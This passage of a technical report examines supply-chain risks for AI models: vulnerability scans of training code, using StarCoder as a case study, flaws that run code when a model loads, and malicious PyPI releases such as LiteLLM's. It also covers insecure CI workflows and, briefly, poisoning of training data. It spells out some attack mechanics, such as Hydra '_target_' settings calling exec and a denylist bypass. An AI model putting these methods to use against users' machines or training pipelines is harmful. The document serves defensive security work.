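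The researchers' main example is CVE-2023-6730, one of the five records that match StarCoder's version of transformers. They found that it affected 1,336 packages, 16 of them directly. A training project could therefore have this flaw without naming transformers in its own files.

In this count, a package is affected if it depends on a vulnerable package, directly or through others. Hu and colleagues caution that the flaw matters to a project only if the project's code, or a package it uses, calls the vulnerable function. When they had no version information for a package, they assumed the latest version, which may have added or removed some connections.

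Only 1,058 of the 13,486 packages are frameworks for training or fine-tuning, while 3,165 are gateways, which pass requests between applications and models. The map therefore mostly covers software for using models, although software for training them uses some of the same popular packages, such as transformers.

A scan of an application built on a language model can miss many packages if it ignores transitive dependencies. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,859 applications collected from Hugging Face. Their dependency files named 6,089 packages, counting each version separately. Following the transitive dependencies added another 2,773, so the files omitted nearly a third of the total. Ma and colleagues found 1,229 flaws listed in OSV for these packages.

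### A comparison with construction software

The finding that three quarters of language-model projects allow a vulnerable package means little without a comparison, and one is available from the building industry. In *What Is Under the Hood?*, Tamanna and Uddin (2026) examined 904 GitHub repositories of software for tasks such as scheduling building work and checking digital plans of buildings. They fixed each repository at one commit and ran OSV-Scanner on its dependency files and lockfiles.

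The scan succeeded for 494 repositories, and 395 of them (80.0%) had at least one match.

| Repositories | With a match | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, with a dependency file | 25 of 33 | 75.8% |
| Construction, all successful scans | 395 of 494 | 80.0% |
| Construction, Python packages | 150 of 210 | 71.4% |
| Construction, lockfiles only | 253 of 263 | 96.2% |

The Python row is the fairest comparison because Liu and colleagues looked only at Python packages. The two shares are close, and a sample of 33 projects is too small to show whether they differ. The 95% confidence interval for the language models runs from about 59% to 87%, which includes both the Python figure and the overall figure for construction.

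The surveys also used different methods. Liu and colleagues counted any version range that included a vulnerable version, which raises their figure. OSV-Scanner can look up the transitive dependencies of a requirements.txt file, which raises the construction figure. Tamanna and Uddin also worked more than a year later, when there were many more records to match. They warn against using their results to rank construction software against other fields.

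Some of the construction projects also use AI, such as image recognition to check whether workers are wearing helmets. An affected version of PyTorch appeared in 72 repositories, nearly half as many as the 150 with an affected Python package. Comparing the two samples therefore partly means comparing AI code with other AI code.

Liu and colleagues compared flaws in language-model packages with those in an earlier study of 698 Python packages. The median delay before disclosure was 56.2 months for the language-model packages and 39 months for the others. High-severity flaws made up 30.2% of the total for the language-model packages, against 25.4% in the earlier study. They conclude that flaws in language-model software are generally more severe and take longer to discover. But 71% of the flaws they studied come from three packages, two of which are ordinary web and server software, so these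 differences may have little to do with language models.

On this evidence, the code behind AI models is about as likely as other Python code to use a package with a known flaw. Most sizable software projects seem to contain known flaws. Tamanna and Uddin cite a commercial audit that found them in 86% of 965 codebases.

Having at least one match does little to distinguish one project from another. Severity ratings don't help much either, since 97.2% of the affected model-building repositories had a match of high or critical severity. The number of matches varies far more. The median affected repository had 50 distinct flaws in 12 packages, and the highest total was 507.

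The result depends strongly on how many packages a scanner can match, and the 96.2% for lockfiles reflects this because a lockfile lists many more of them. Repositories with lockfiles also differ in other ways, including their programming languages, so the more complete lists may not account for the whole gap. Still, a developer who publishes a full lockfile can easily look worse in a survey than one who publishes a list of three package names.

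### How many models a scan can reach

All these percentages leave out projects that nobody could scan. A rough calculation for 1,000 Hugging Face models shows how many such projects there might be.

| Stage | Rate | Models left |
|---|---|---|
| Published models | | 1,000 |
| Model card links to a GitHub repository | 11%, from Lazarine and colleagues | 110 |
| Repository has a dependency file | 33 of 52, from Liu and colleagues | 70 |
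| File allows a vulnerable version | 25 of 33, from Liu and colleagues | 53 |

The scan would produce results for about 70 of the 1,000 models. The finding that 76% had a vulnerable package in their training code applies only to those 70, so reporting it for all 1,000 would be wrong. Reporting 5% would also be wrong, because that would count the other 930 as safe.

The rates come from different samples, so the calculation is only an illustration. The 11% covers all kinds of models on Hugging Face up to January 2024, including many that hardly anyone uses. The 33 out of 52 comes from a sample of well-known language models, whose developers may be more careful to publish a dependency file. If the paper's other count of 30 is correct, about 63 models would remain at that stage instead of 70. The rate was similar in the construction study, where 529 of 904 repositories (58.5%) had a file the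 scanner could use.

An estimate of 70 useful scans is probably too high, because some links would lead to the wrong code and some dependency files would have changed since training. Several models would also share a repository, so the 70 results would come from fewer than 70 separate projects.

Tamanna and Uddin handle this problem well by reporting the 80.0% match rate for successful scans next to the number of repositories they couldn't assess, and by giving 43.7% of all 904 repositories as the minimum share with a match. Coverage varied by type of software. Only 21.4% of the robotics projects had a usable file, compared with 67.9% of the project-management tools. Coverage of AI models probably varies in a similar way. In the 2023 Indiana study, 19% of reinforcement-learning models, which learn by trial and error, had a GitHub link in their model cards, compared with 10% of language models.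 A survey that reported only its successful scans would give reinforcement-learning models about twice the weight they have among published models.

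## What a match says about the deployed model

A scan of BigCode's StarCoder repository matches one vulnerability record for tqdm and at least five for transformers. These matches apply to any machine that installed those versions. An operator who has downloaded StarCoder's weights needs to know whether the flaws could have affected the weights file or could affect the server that runs the model.

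### Three routes from a flaw to a model

| Route | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker used the flaw to tamper with training | Signs of a break-in on the training machines; unexplained changes to the data or weights | The training code never ran the vulnerable function on outside input, or no outsider could reach the machines |
| The operator's server runs the same vulnerable package | A scan of the server finds an affected version | A scan of the server finds a fixed version or no copy at all |
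| The model comes with vulnerable code that runs on loading | Python files, pickle files or settings that the loading software executes | The files at the deployed commit hold only weights and plain settings |

Tampering is the hardest of these to rule out. An intruder who controls a machine can often delete its logs, and few developers keep logs for years. A hash taken at the end of training will reveal a later swap of the weights, but not tampering with the training data, because the hashed weights would already have learned from the altered data.

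The other two routes are much easier to check, with an ordinary scan of the server and a list of the files that come with the model.

If none of the routes applies, the match provides no information about the model artifact. It may still matter to people who plan to rerun the training code.

### The StarCoder matches

BigCode pretrained the model with its Megatron-LM fork, so the matches probably don't describe the machines used for pretraining. According to its model card, StarCoderBase was trained for 24 days on 512 A100 graphics processors. BigCode then trained StarCoderBase on another 35 billion tokens of Python to produce StarCoder, according to slides by Li (2023), StarCoder's lead author.

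StarCoder's 24-day training run must have started before Transformers 4.28.1 came out. Snyk's *transformers* page lists that version's release date as 14 April 2023, and BigCode released StarCoder 20 days later, on 4 May.

The matches are therefore mainly about people who fine-tune StarCoder with BigCode's scripts. What each flaw requires of an attacker narrows them further.

| Record | What an attacker needs | Relevance to StarCoder |
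|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-34062 (tqdm) | Control of the options that someone gives to the tqdm command | Very low: training scripts normally import tqdm and don't run the command |
| CVE-2023-2800 | An account on the machine and favourable conditions | Low: could interrupt work |
| CVE-2023-6730 | A user who loads a hostile file | Unclear from the record |
| CVE-2023-7018 | A user who loads a hostile file with the Transformer-XL tokenizer | None: StarCoder has a different tokenizer |
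| CVE-2024-3568 | A user who loads a hostile checkpoint with TensorFlow code | None: StarCoder uses PyTorch |
| CVE-2024-12720 | Hostile text for the Nougat tokenizer | None: this version has no Nougat code |

A training script that imports tqdm to draw a progress bar never reads tqdm's command-line options, so it doesn't expose the tqdm flaw. OSV's severity rating also assumes that the attack requires some action by a user.

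OSV's *GHSA-282v-666c-3fvg* (2023) scores CVE-2023-2800 as affecting only whether the system keeps running, not the secrecy or integrity of data. By that assessment, an attacker could have crashed a fine-tuning run but not changed its weights.

Three of the records involve deserialization, which is a more plausible way to tamper with training. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1978*, the entry for CVE-2024-3568, describes an attacker who tricks someone into loading a harmless-looking checkpoint during normal training. But the faulty function is in the TensorFlow part of transformers, and BigCode's scripts use PyTorch. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting transformers package, versions [,4.36.0)* (2023) traces CVE-2023-7018 to the tokenizer for Transformer-XL, an older language model.

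CVE-2023-6730 is the only one of the six that can't be settled from the public records. OSV's *GHSA-3863-2447-669p* (2023) rates it critical, at 9.0 out of 10, but describes it in a single sentence that doesn't name the vulnerable function, so an investigator would have to read the code change that fixed it.

Later records add more matches of the same kind. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-228* concerns files for MaskFormer, an image model, and an attack requires a user to open a malicious file. *PYSEC-2025-213* is closer to StarCoder because it concerns code that reads GPT-2 checkpoints made with Megatron. StarCoder has a modified GPT-2 design, and somebody must have converted its Megatron checkpoint into the format that transformers loads.

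Even if BigCode used the vulnerable code for that conversion, it ran the code on its own checkpoint. To exploit the flaw, an attacker would have had to replace the checkpoint first, and anyone able to do that could have altered the weights directly. The flaw is a bigger problem for someone who converts a stranger's checkpoint.

None of these matches is a reason to distrust StarCoder's published weights, but the same old version of transformers can still end up on a live server. The repository for StarChat-beta, a chat model descended from StarCoder, includes a *requirements.txt* from Hugging Face that pins transformers to version 4.28.1. An operator who installs from that file puts this 2023 version on the server, where an ordinary scan will find it.

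### When the user's version matters more than the trainer's

The version of PyTorch used to train a model can be misleading, as CVE-2025-32434 shows. PyTorch loads saved files with `torch.load`, whose `weights_only` setting is supposed to stop a pickle file from running code. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed that in versions up to 2.5.1, a hostile file could run code even with the setting on. They had already fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0.

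Suppose a developer trains a model with PyTorch 2.4 and a user loads it with 2.7. An upstream scan reports the flaw, but the user is safe from it. If the developer instead trains with 2.7 and the user loads the file with 2.5.1, the scan reports nothing, yet a hostile file could take over the user's machine.

The PyTorch version used for training matters if the developer started from someone else's pickle-based weights, because the flaw could then have let an attacker into the training system. Otherwise, the flaw affects people who load weights files, and a file made with a vulnerable version is no more dangerous than one made with a fixed version. Users can avoid the problem by loading safetensors files with software that doesn't pass them to `torch.load`.

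Whether a deployed model is vulnerable can depend on the versions of two packages. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Transformers package* describes a flaw in transformers' Trainer class, which runs a standard training loop. The class loads one of its checkpoint files without turning on `weights_only`. With PyTorch versions below 2.6, this allows a malicious checkpoint to run code. A scanner that checks only the transformers version against the advisory can't determine whether an installation is vulnerable.

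Another 2026 record, CVE-2026-4372, covers every version of transformers before 5.3.0, according to GitLab. An attacker puts the name of their own Hugging Face repository in a model's config.json, and transformers downloads and runs code from that repository without warning when the victim loads the model. StarCoder's version, 4.28.1, also matches this record, but probably wrongly, because the flaw depends on a way of fetching attention code that was added to transformers long after 2023. An operator running a more recent version before 5.3.0 has much more reason to worry, whichever version the model's developer used.

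### Settings and code that run on loading

Some libraries run code when they load a model because of how they read its settings. Hydra, which Meta maintains, builds parts of a program from a configuration file. A setting called `_target_` names the Python class to create, and other settings provide its arguments.

Unit 42 found that three AI libraries passed settings from downloaded models to Hydra without checking them. Those settings can name any Python class or function for Hydra to call, including `exec`, which runs text as code. An attacker could copy a popular model, add a `_target_` setting that names `exec`, and upload the result as an improved version. The attacker's code would run as soon as someone loaded the model with a vulnerable library.

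| Library | Developer | Where the settings are | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | Nvidia | A file inside the .nemo archive | Version 2.3.2 (CVE-2025-23304) |
| Uni2TS | Salesforce | config.json, next to the weights | July 2025 (CVE-2026-22584) |
| FlexTok | Apple and EPFL, a Swiss university | config.json or the header of the weights file | June 2025 |

Uni2TS and FlexTok load only safetensors weights. That format makes the weights safe to read, but it doesn't restrict what a library does with the settings afterwards. A user who checks only that a model is in safetensors format could still load a malicious one.

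NeMo is also a training framework, so an upstream scan may well report CVE-2025-23304 for a model trained with it. The flaw had been in NeMo since at least 2020, and more than 700 models on Hugging Face use NeMo's format. The risk to a user from one of these models depends on the user's version of NeMo and on the `_target_` values in the model file, which an investigator can read. Unit 42 had found no malicious models of this kind by December 2025.

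Blocking a list of dangerous function names is a weak fix. Hydra's developers added such a list, but an attacker can get around it with a name such as `enum.bltns.eval`, which reaches Python's `eval` function through an unrelated module. Nvidia's fix is better because NeMo now imports the object a setting names and checks the object itself before running it. Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face. Almost 50 of them use Hydra, though not necessarily unsafely.

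Other models come with their own Python files, usually because the standard libraries don't include their design. The transformers library is supposed to run these files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The code then gets the same access to the computer as any other program the user runs. Some developers in online discussions collected for *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* thought the setting only allowed the library to load metadata.

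None of the five model-sharing sites in that study isolates the code while it runs. Hugging Face's security scanners reported nothing in the code that runs when a model loads, but they mainly look for malicious contents in saved model files and don't examine source code for mistakes. The researchers' static analysers flagged more, though many findings were trivial. On Hugging Face, 78% of the warnings from one analyser, Bandit, were about `assert` statements, which developers use to check their assumptions.

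People can be casual about turning on `trust_remote_code`. BigCode's loading example on the StarCoderBase model card turns it on, but an automatically generated example on the same page leaves it off, so the model doesn't seem to need it. Anyone who copies BigCode's example gives permission to run code that somebody might add to the repository later. An operator can rule this out by loading a fixed commit and checking that it has no Python files.

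### Present on the training day, or known by then

Investigators often ask whether a model's developer used vulnerable packages, but this combines two questions. The first is which flaws the packages contained on the day of training, since an attacker could have exploited any of them. The second is which of those flaws were public by then. A scan could have revealed only the public flaws to the developer, and many more attackers would have known about them than about unpublished ones.

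The six StarCoder records show how the result changes while the software stays the same.

| Date of scan | Matches | Added since the previous scan |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2023 (release) | 0 | |
| 31 May 2023 | 1 | CVE-2023-2800 |
| 31 December 2023 | 3 | CVE-2023-6730, CVE-2023-7018 |
| 31 December 2024 | 5 | CVE-2024-3568, CVE-2024-34062 |
| 31 December 2025 | 6 | CVE-2024-12720 |

An attacker on release day would have had to find the flaws independently or hear of them privately. By January 2024, a company that fine-tuned StarCoder with the same requirements file could have found three records, two of which described how a malicious file could run code.

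A scanner can find which flaws were public on a past date by filtering records by publication date, but it should use the earliest date among each flaw's aliases. The Python database's record for CVE-2024-3568 has a 2026 number, although the flaw had been public since 2024. A filter that used only the Python record would miss the flaw for those two years.

The date filter doesn't establish that a flaw was present, as the false match for Nougat shows.

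Nearly every version of a package accumulates matches as it ages. By mid-2026, Snyk listed 27 flaws for transformers 4.28.1, two of them critical, and the same number at each severity level for all 17 releases from 4.23.0 to 4.29.2. Liu and colleagues found that in the typical package with any reported flaw, at least one flaw affected 87.5% of the versions. A match on a three-year-old training environment is therefore weak evidence that its developer was careless.

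### Reachability analysis and VEX statements

Reading each record by hand, as was done for StarCoder, is slow, and reachability analysis automates part of the work. A tool identifies the vulnerable function, maps which functions in the program call which others, and looks for a path from the program's starting points to that function. If it finds no path, it dismisses the match.

The study of code on model-sharing sites used this method to decide which files to examine. Its researchers started from the files that run on loading, followed the calls, and kept 67,009 of 128,487 Python files (52%). They acknowledge that they may have missed some files, because a Python program can choose what to import or call while it runs.

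Each step can go wrong. The tool can't start if the record doesn't name a vulnerable function, as with CVE-2023-6730. A path may also exist but never run in practice. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MongoDB, a database that includes a vulnerable version of the Brotli compression library. MongoDB contains code that could call Brotli, but by default it compresses network messages with other methods.

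Suppliers can publish a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, a machine-readable declaration of whether a known flaw affects a product. A supplier who declares a product unaffected can give a reason, such as that the product doesn't contain the flawed component or never runs the vulnerable code. A scanner that reads VEX statements can then hide the match.

BigCode could truthfully say that the tqdm flaw doesn't affect StarCoder's weights, because the weights file doesn't contain tqdm. But it could say the same of every package that stayed on the training machines, including one an attacker had used to poison the model. VEX was designed for flaws inside a product, and a statement about the weights alone can't rule out tampering. A developer would need to make a separate statement about the training environment and support it with evidence from the training run.

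### Measured error rates

*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tests how well tools and language models judge whether a flaw affects a project. Its 75 cases come from popular GitHub projects in Go, Java and Python. In each case, a developer had changed a dependency file and mentioned a CVE. Experts spent about 30 minutes per case deciding whether the flaw could affect the project.

Only 22 of the 75 projects (29.3%) were affected, and 38 of the other 53 never ran the vulnerable code. The projects were general software, so the share for training code may differ.

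The published percentages for the scanners correspond to these counts.

| Tool | Cases | Reported as affected | Correct reports | Affected projects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSV-Scanner | 75 | 62 | 17 | 5 |
| Trivy | 75 | 50 | 13 | 9 |
| OSV-Scanner, Go only | 30 | 29 | 7 | 0 |
| OSV-Scanner with reachability, Go only | 30 | 21 | 6 | 1 |
| govulncheck, Go only | 30 | 9 | 2 | 5 |

Reachability analysis reduced OSV-Scanner's false alarms on the Go projects from 22 to 15, but it also filtered out one of the seven real cases. Govulncheck, the Go developers' own tool, only works on projects that build, and it finished scanning only 19 of the 30. Results are sometimes much better in other languages. Barsch and colleagues cite a JavaScript tool, VulTracer, that removed 94% of the false positives from a standard scanner.

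Shi and colleagues could not test reachability tools on Python because reliable records of vulnerable functions exist only for Go. This is a serious gap for upstream scanning because most training code is in Python. A tool meant to filter Python matches by reachability should come with its own measured error rate.

Language-model agents, which can read files, run commands and search the web, did considerably better than the scanners. Each agent received the project's code and a CVE number, and had to decide whether the project was affected and, if not, why.

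| Agent | Correct on affected or not | Affected projects found | Correct on the reason as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 72.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4% | 87.9% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0% | 68.2% | 76.0% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because answering "not affected" every time would have been correct in 70.7% of cases. GPT-5.5 was slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6, but it missed more than a quarter of the affected cases, while Opus missed about an eighth. Opus, at about $0.60 per case, was arguably the better choice for a security team.

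Reviewers confirmed 88.3% of the human experts' initial labels and changed the rest after discussion, which suggests that one expert working alone might do about as well as the best agents.

The agents were weakest on Python. The F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 71.3% for Python and 81.3% for Go across four agents. Shi and colleagues suggest that Python's loosely specified dependencies may explain the gap. Its size is uncertain because there were only 20 Python cases.

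Barsch and colleagues obtained much worse results in November 2026, with newer models. Their 54 C and C++ cases were split equally among projects with an exploitable flaw in a library, projects with a library flaw that nobody could exploit, and projects whose library had no known flaw. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on affected and unaffected projects, so giving the same answer every time scores 50%.

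Working alone, the agents scored between 55.6% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 66.7% (Qwen 3.8, an open-weight model). On the same measure, Opus 4.6 would have scored about 88% on VEX-Bench. The libraries without a known flaw account for part of the difference, because six of the eight agents correctly cleared fewer than 34% of those projects. Without that group, Opus 5.5 would have scored about 71%. The scoring was also strict, because it counted "potentially affected" as "affected".

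Barsch and colleagues then had other models check the agent's claims against a log of what it had done, and gave the agent a second attempt with this feedback. With four judges, Qwen 3.8 reached 81.9%. A single judge was less reliable and lowered the score in five of 16 pairings.

In nine of 32 reviewed assessments of affected projects, the agent examined a newer, fixed version of the software and concluded that the project was safe. This error would be especially damaging in an upstream scan, and an agent would have many chances to make it because such a scan is always about old versions. The test setup didn't force the agent to stay on the right version. An investigator should give the agent only the code from the training commit and check the log to see which files it read.

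Agents also treated a lack of evidence as proof in 37 of the 96 reviewed assessments. Stronger models released since both studies may make fewer of these errors. An investigator would still want to see the function, the input and the path behind each verdict.

### Patching everything regardless

Some security teams would rather update every package that has a match than assess each one, and they have good reasons. An expert needs about half an hour per case, so assessing the 27 flaws that Snyk lists for transformers would take nearly two working days, while one upgrade would probably remove most of them. Assessments are also sometimes wrong, and the next change to the code may add a call to a function that the program never uses today.

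The usual reply is that there are too many alerts. Shi and colleagues describe analysts who spend so much time on false alarms that they overlook serious flaws. In their test, 45 of OSV-Scanner's 62 reports were wrong. Updating also takes work. Moving StarCoder's fine-tuning scripts from transformers 4.28.1 to 5.3.0 is a major version change, and somebody would probably have to rewrite parts of them.

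Regular bulk updates seem the better policy for training code that people still run, with individual assessments for flaws that have no fix or whose fix breaks something. Bulk updates also protect the next training run from flaws that an assessor would have wrongly dismissed.

The closest equivalent to patching a finished model would be retraining it with fixed packages. For StarCoderBase, that would take 512 processors another 24 days, or about 295,000 processor-hours, and new vulnerability records would probably match the new packages within months. A flaw in a progress bar's command-line options would not justify this. Before retraining or withdrawing a model, a developer would need evidence that someone could have exploited a flaw to change the weights.

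## Dangers that have no vulnerability record

An investigator who correctly matched the exact version of every package on a training machine against vulnerability records would still miss many attacks. A vulnerability record describes a mistake in a package that its developers released. Attackers don't need such a mistake if they can put their own code into a package, steal a password or change the training data.

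### Malicious releases

A malicious release is a version of a package to which someone has deliberately added harmful code. Attackers have done this several times to packages that AI developers use.

| Package | What the attackers did | Time on PyPI | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Uploaded their own package under a name that PyTorch used | About 5 days | 4 January 2023 |
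| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Added code to four releases | Gone by 11 December | 10 December 2024 |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Uploaded two altered releases | 2 hours 32 minutes | The same day |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Added three files to a release | 1 hour 44 minutes | 29 October 2026, eight days later |

The malicious code was never in the projects' published source code, so a scan of their repositories would not have found it.

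PyTorch's developers publish daily test versions, called nightly builds, on their own package index. In 2022 these builds needed a package called torchtriton from that index, and somebody uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name. According to PyTorch, PyPI took precedence over their index, so pip installed the package from PyPI instead.

The package contained a program that collected the machine's environment variables, its SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It sent this data out disguised as web address lookups. The program ran only when other code imported triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. Stable releases of PyTorch were not affected.

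This attack would have been hard to detect with an upstream scan, even given a complete list of packages, because "torchtriton" was the correct name. The investigator would also have needed to know which index the file came from. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting torchtriton package, versions [0,]* (2023) appeared five days after PyTorch's developers learned of the attack, and it lists no CVE number.

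The ultralytics package trains and runs YOLO models, which find objects in images. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) names versions 8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 as malicious. These versions downloaded and ran cryptocurrency-mining software when a program created a YOLO model, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024).

That record came out on 10 December, at least four days after the attack was first reported, since it links to an article about the attack from 6 December. The record also lists versions 8.3.43 and 8.3.44, which PyPI does not count among the malicious ones, so an investigator who finds either version on a training machine may have a clean copy.

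LiteLLM gives programs a single way to send requests to models from many companies. A training project might use it to have another model write or grade examples. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which stole passwords, SSH keys and cloud credentials. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that version 1.82.7 stole data only if a program imported the affected file. Version 1.82.8 included a .pth file, which Python reads each time it starts, so installing the package was enough.

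The two first-hand accounts differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more believable because PyPI runs the index and received the first complaint 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload.

People downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations took whichever version was newest. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because it used specific versions rather than the newest ones.

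The Python database's record, reproduced in Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026), gives its publication time as 16:15 UTC, about three hours after PyPI had blocked the releases. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware, had already added an update timed at 12:30 to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). GitHub's advisory, listed by OSV as *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026), followed the next afternoon.

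LiteLLM 1.107.0 reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC on 21 October with three extra files, which together stole credentials and fetched new code from the attackers every hour. As in March, a .pth file ran the malware whenever Python started. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the release stayed on PyPI until 13:23 UTC and that several Docker tags, including "latest", pointed to infected images for another hour.

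### Records for malicious packages

OSV keeps separate records for malicious packages, with identifiers that start with MAL instead of CVE. These records come from *Malicious Packages*, a public collection run by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The collection accepts reports of hijacked accounts, misleading package names and substitutes like torchtriton, but excludes ordinary vulnerability reports.

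The collection dates from October 2023. Before then, package indexes commonly deleted malicious packages and their metadata, often without leaving a public record (Brown and Harush Kadouri, 2023). An investigator looking into a model from 2021 can therefore expect gaps in the record.

*Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) shows how a scanner uses these records. MAL-2022-7441, for example, covers every version of "reuests", a package named to catch people who mistype "requests". Douglas made a harmless package with that name to test a scanner, which matched it by name and version alone. OSV-Scanner reports MAL records along with ordinary vulnerabilities, so one scan can cover both.

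A MAL record normally appears after the malicious package is released, because somebody has to notice the release, examine it and report it. Douglas, who works for the package-hosting company Cloudsmith, writes that most malicious packages have a record within three days. He gives no data, and the October release of LiteLLM took longer to get one.

The LiteLLM record also shows why an investigator should read the whole record, not just its identifier. OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026) covers both the March and the October attacks, although they used different malware and may have been carried out by different people. Its description of version 1.107.0 begins with a detailed account of the stolen data, but further down, text from one contributor, Amazon Inspector, reports no malicious behaviour in the same version.

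Its dates are misleading too. The record has a publication time of 11:15 UTC on 24 March, but the first report entered the collection at 22:11. The earlier time comes from an automated detector whose report arrived two days later. A developer who searched the collection at noon that day would have found nothing.

PyTorch Lightning, a library for organising training runs, is closer to what an upstream scan usually covers. Attackers compromised versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 on 30 April 2026, and GCVE's *MAL-2026-3201* (2026) shows a MAL record dated the same day. The Python database's record, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), followed 60 days later.

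The two records don't match the same installations. The MAL record uses the package name "lightning" and lists versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, while the Python record uses "pytorch-lightning" and lists only 2.6.3, although its description names both. A scanner that read only the Python record would miss a training machine with lightning 2.6.2. The incident also has a CVE number, CVE-2026-44484, so malicious releases sometimes appear in ordinary vulnerability databases.

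Late records are less of a problem for an investigator than for the developer who installed the package, because an upstream scan usually happens months or years later. Deleted files are a bigger problem. Suppose a developer installed LiteLLM at noon UTC on 24 March 2026 from a dependency file with no version number. The machine would probably have received 1.82.8. PyPI no longer offers the malicious versions, so an investigator who recreated the installation with the date filter described earlier would get 1.82.6 or older, and the scan would find no MAL record. A lockfile or an installation log from that day would show which version was installed.

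Developers can reduce the risk by refusing very new releases. uv can ignore files newer than a chosen age, such as three days, and PyPI recommends this kind of delay. A three-day delay would have blocked both LiteLLM attacks, but it might not have blocked torchtriton for the whole period, because nobody told PyTorch's developers about that package until its fifth or sixth day. The delay also holds back urgent fixes, so tools such as Dependabot skip it for security updates. If a model-building repository had this setting on the training day, that is fairly good evidence that its machines avoided a short-lived malicious release.

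### Insecure build workflows

Many projects let GitHub build and publish their releases automatically, using workflow files that list the commands to run and the events that start them. A mistake in a workflow can let an outsider change a release even if every package in the project is sound.

The first malicious Ultralytics releases came from such a mistake. According to Snyk, the attacker submitted two pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. Each proposal automatically started a workflow called format.yml, through a trigger that PyPI advises projects to avoid. The workflow inserted the name of the proposal's branch into a command without checking it, so an attacker could put a command in the branch name and GitHub would run it.

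The attacker then tampered with the build cache, where GitHub keeps files between runs to save time. When Ultralytics next built a release, the workflow used the altered files. The finished package contained the mining code, but the source code looked normal.

Workflow files are normally in the repository, so an investigator can check them for unsafe triggers and similar problems with a static analyser called zizmor. Composition analysis doesn't look for these problems, even if its list of packages is complete. A zizmor finding shows only that an attack was possible, so an investigator would need other evidence to show that one happened.

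For Ultralytics, that evidence came from attestations, the signed statements that PyPI stores about how some files were made. The first malicious releases had attestations from the project's own workflow, so investigators knew that the code had come from the repository or entered during the build. They eventually traced it to the cache. The later releases had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository. The attacker had uploaded them with an old PyPI token (a password for programs) that was still available to the workflow.

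Workflows have their own dependencies, which may not appear in the project's package list. LiteLLM's workflow ran Trivy, a common vulnerability scanner that attackers had compromised. LiteLLM believes the compromise exposed its publishing credentials. PyPI recommends identifying such tools by commit instead of by version tag, which is also the safer way to download models.

Model developers who use a workflow to convert or upload weights have the same weakness. A carelessly configured trigger could let a stranger change the files before they reach Hugging Face, even if the packages in the training script have no known flaws.

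### Stolen publishing credentials

Someone with a project's publishing credentials can release a new version without finding any flaw in the project's code or workflow. In March, attackers bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process by uploading their files directly to PyPI.

The best evidence of such an upload is a difference between the published package and its source. After the attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier PyPI releases and 20 Docker images with the corresponding commits in its repository, and they all matched. An outside investigator can make the same comparison if the repository is public and a copy of the package survives. A lockfile with hashes helps identify the right copy.

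LiteLLM then adopted Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from a specified workflow and issues passwords that expire too soon for an attacker to save for later. But the October attackers had credentials for GitHub instead of PyPI. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Wang (2026) traces the attack to a master key that somebody had committed to a public repository in May. The key led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that the attackers used stolen tokens both to push the malicious release and to approve it.

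LiteLLM's official pipeline built and signed the October release, so it would have passed a check of its origin. But comparing the release with its source would have revealed three extra files that were not in the v1.107.0 tag on GitHub.

A stolen password can also affect a model that never used the compromised package. Suppose an engineer installs LiteLLM 1.82.8 on a laptop to try it out, and the laptop holds a key to the cloud storage where a training run saves its weights. The malware sends the key to the attackers, who log in a week later and replace a checkpoint. LiteLLM would not appear in the model's list of dependencies. The best evidence would be the storage provider's access log, which could show writes to the folder from an unfamiliar address, but only if the developer had turned on logging and kept the logs.

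### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker changes what a model learns by adding or altering examples in its training data. Someone could add a few hundred false examples to the hospital group's discharge letters so that the summaries leave out allergies whenever a letter mentions a particular drug. The training script and its packages would stay the same.

Data can change even without an attacker. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the owner of a data source may alter its contents or cleaning procedure while every version number in the project that uses it stays the same. A new rule in the data collection software can also change the mix of examples, even if the original sources and training code stay the same. A package scanner has nothing to compare in either case.

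Harmful material can be a tiny part of a dataset. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. That is about one sample in five million. The images may have been included by accident rather than as deliberate poisoning, but researchers could still find them only by examining the data. Nobody could list all the models derived from the dataset.

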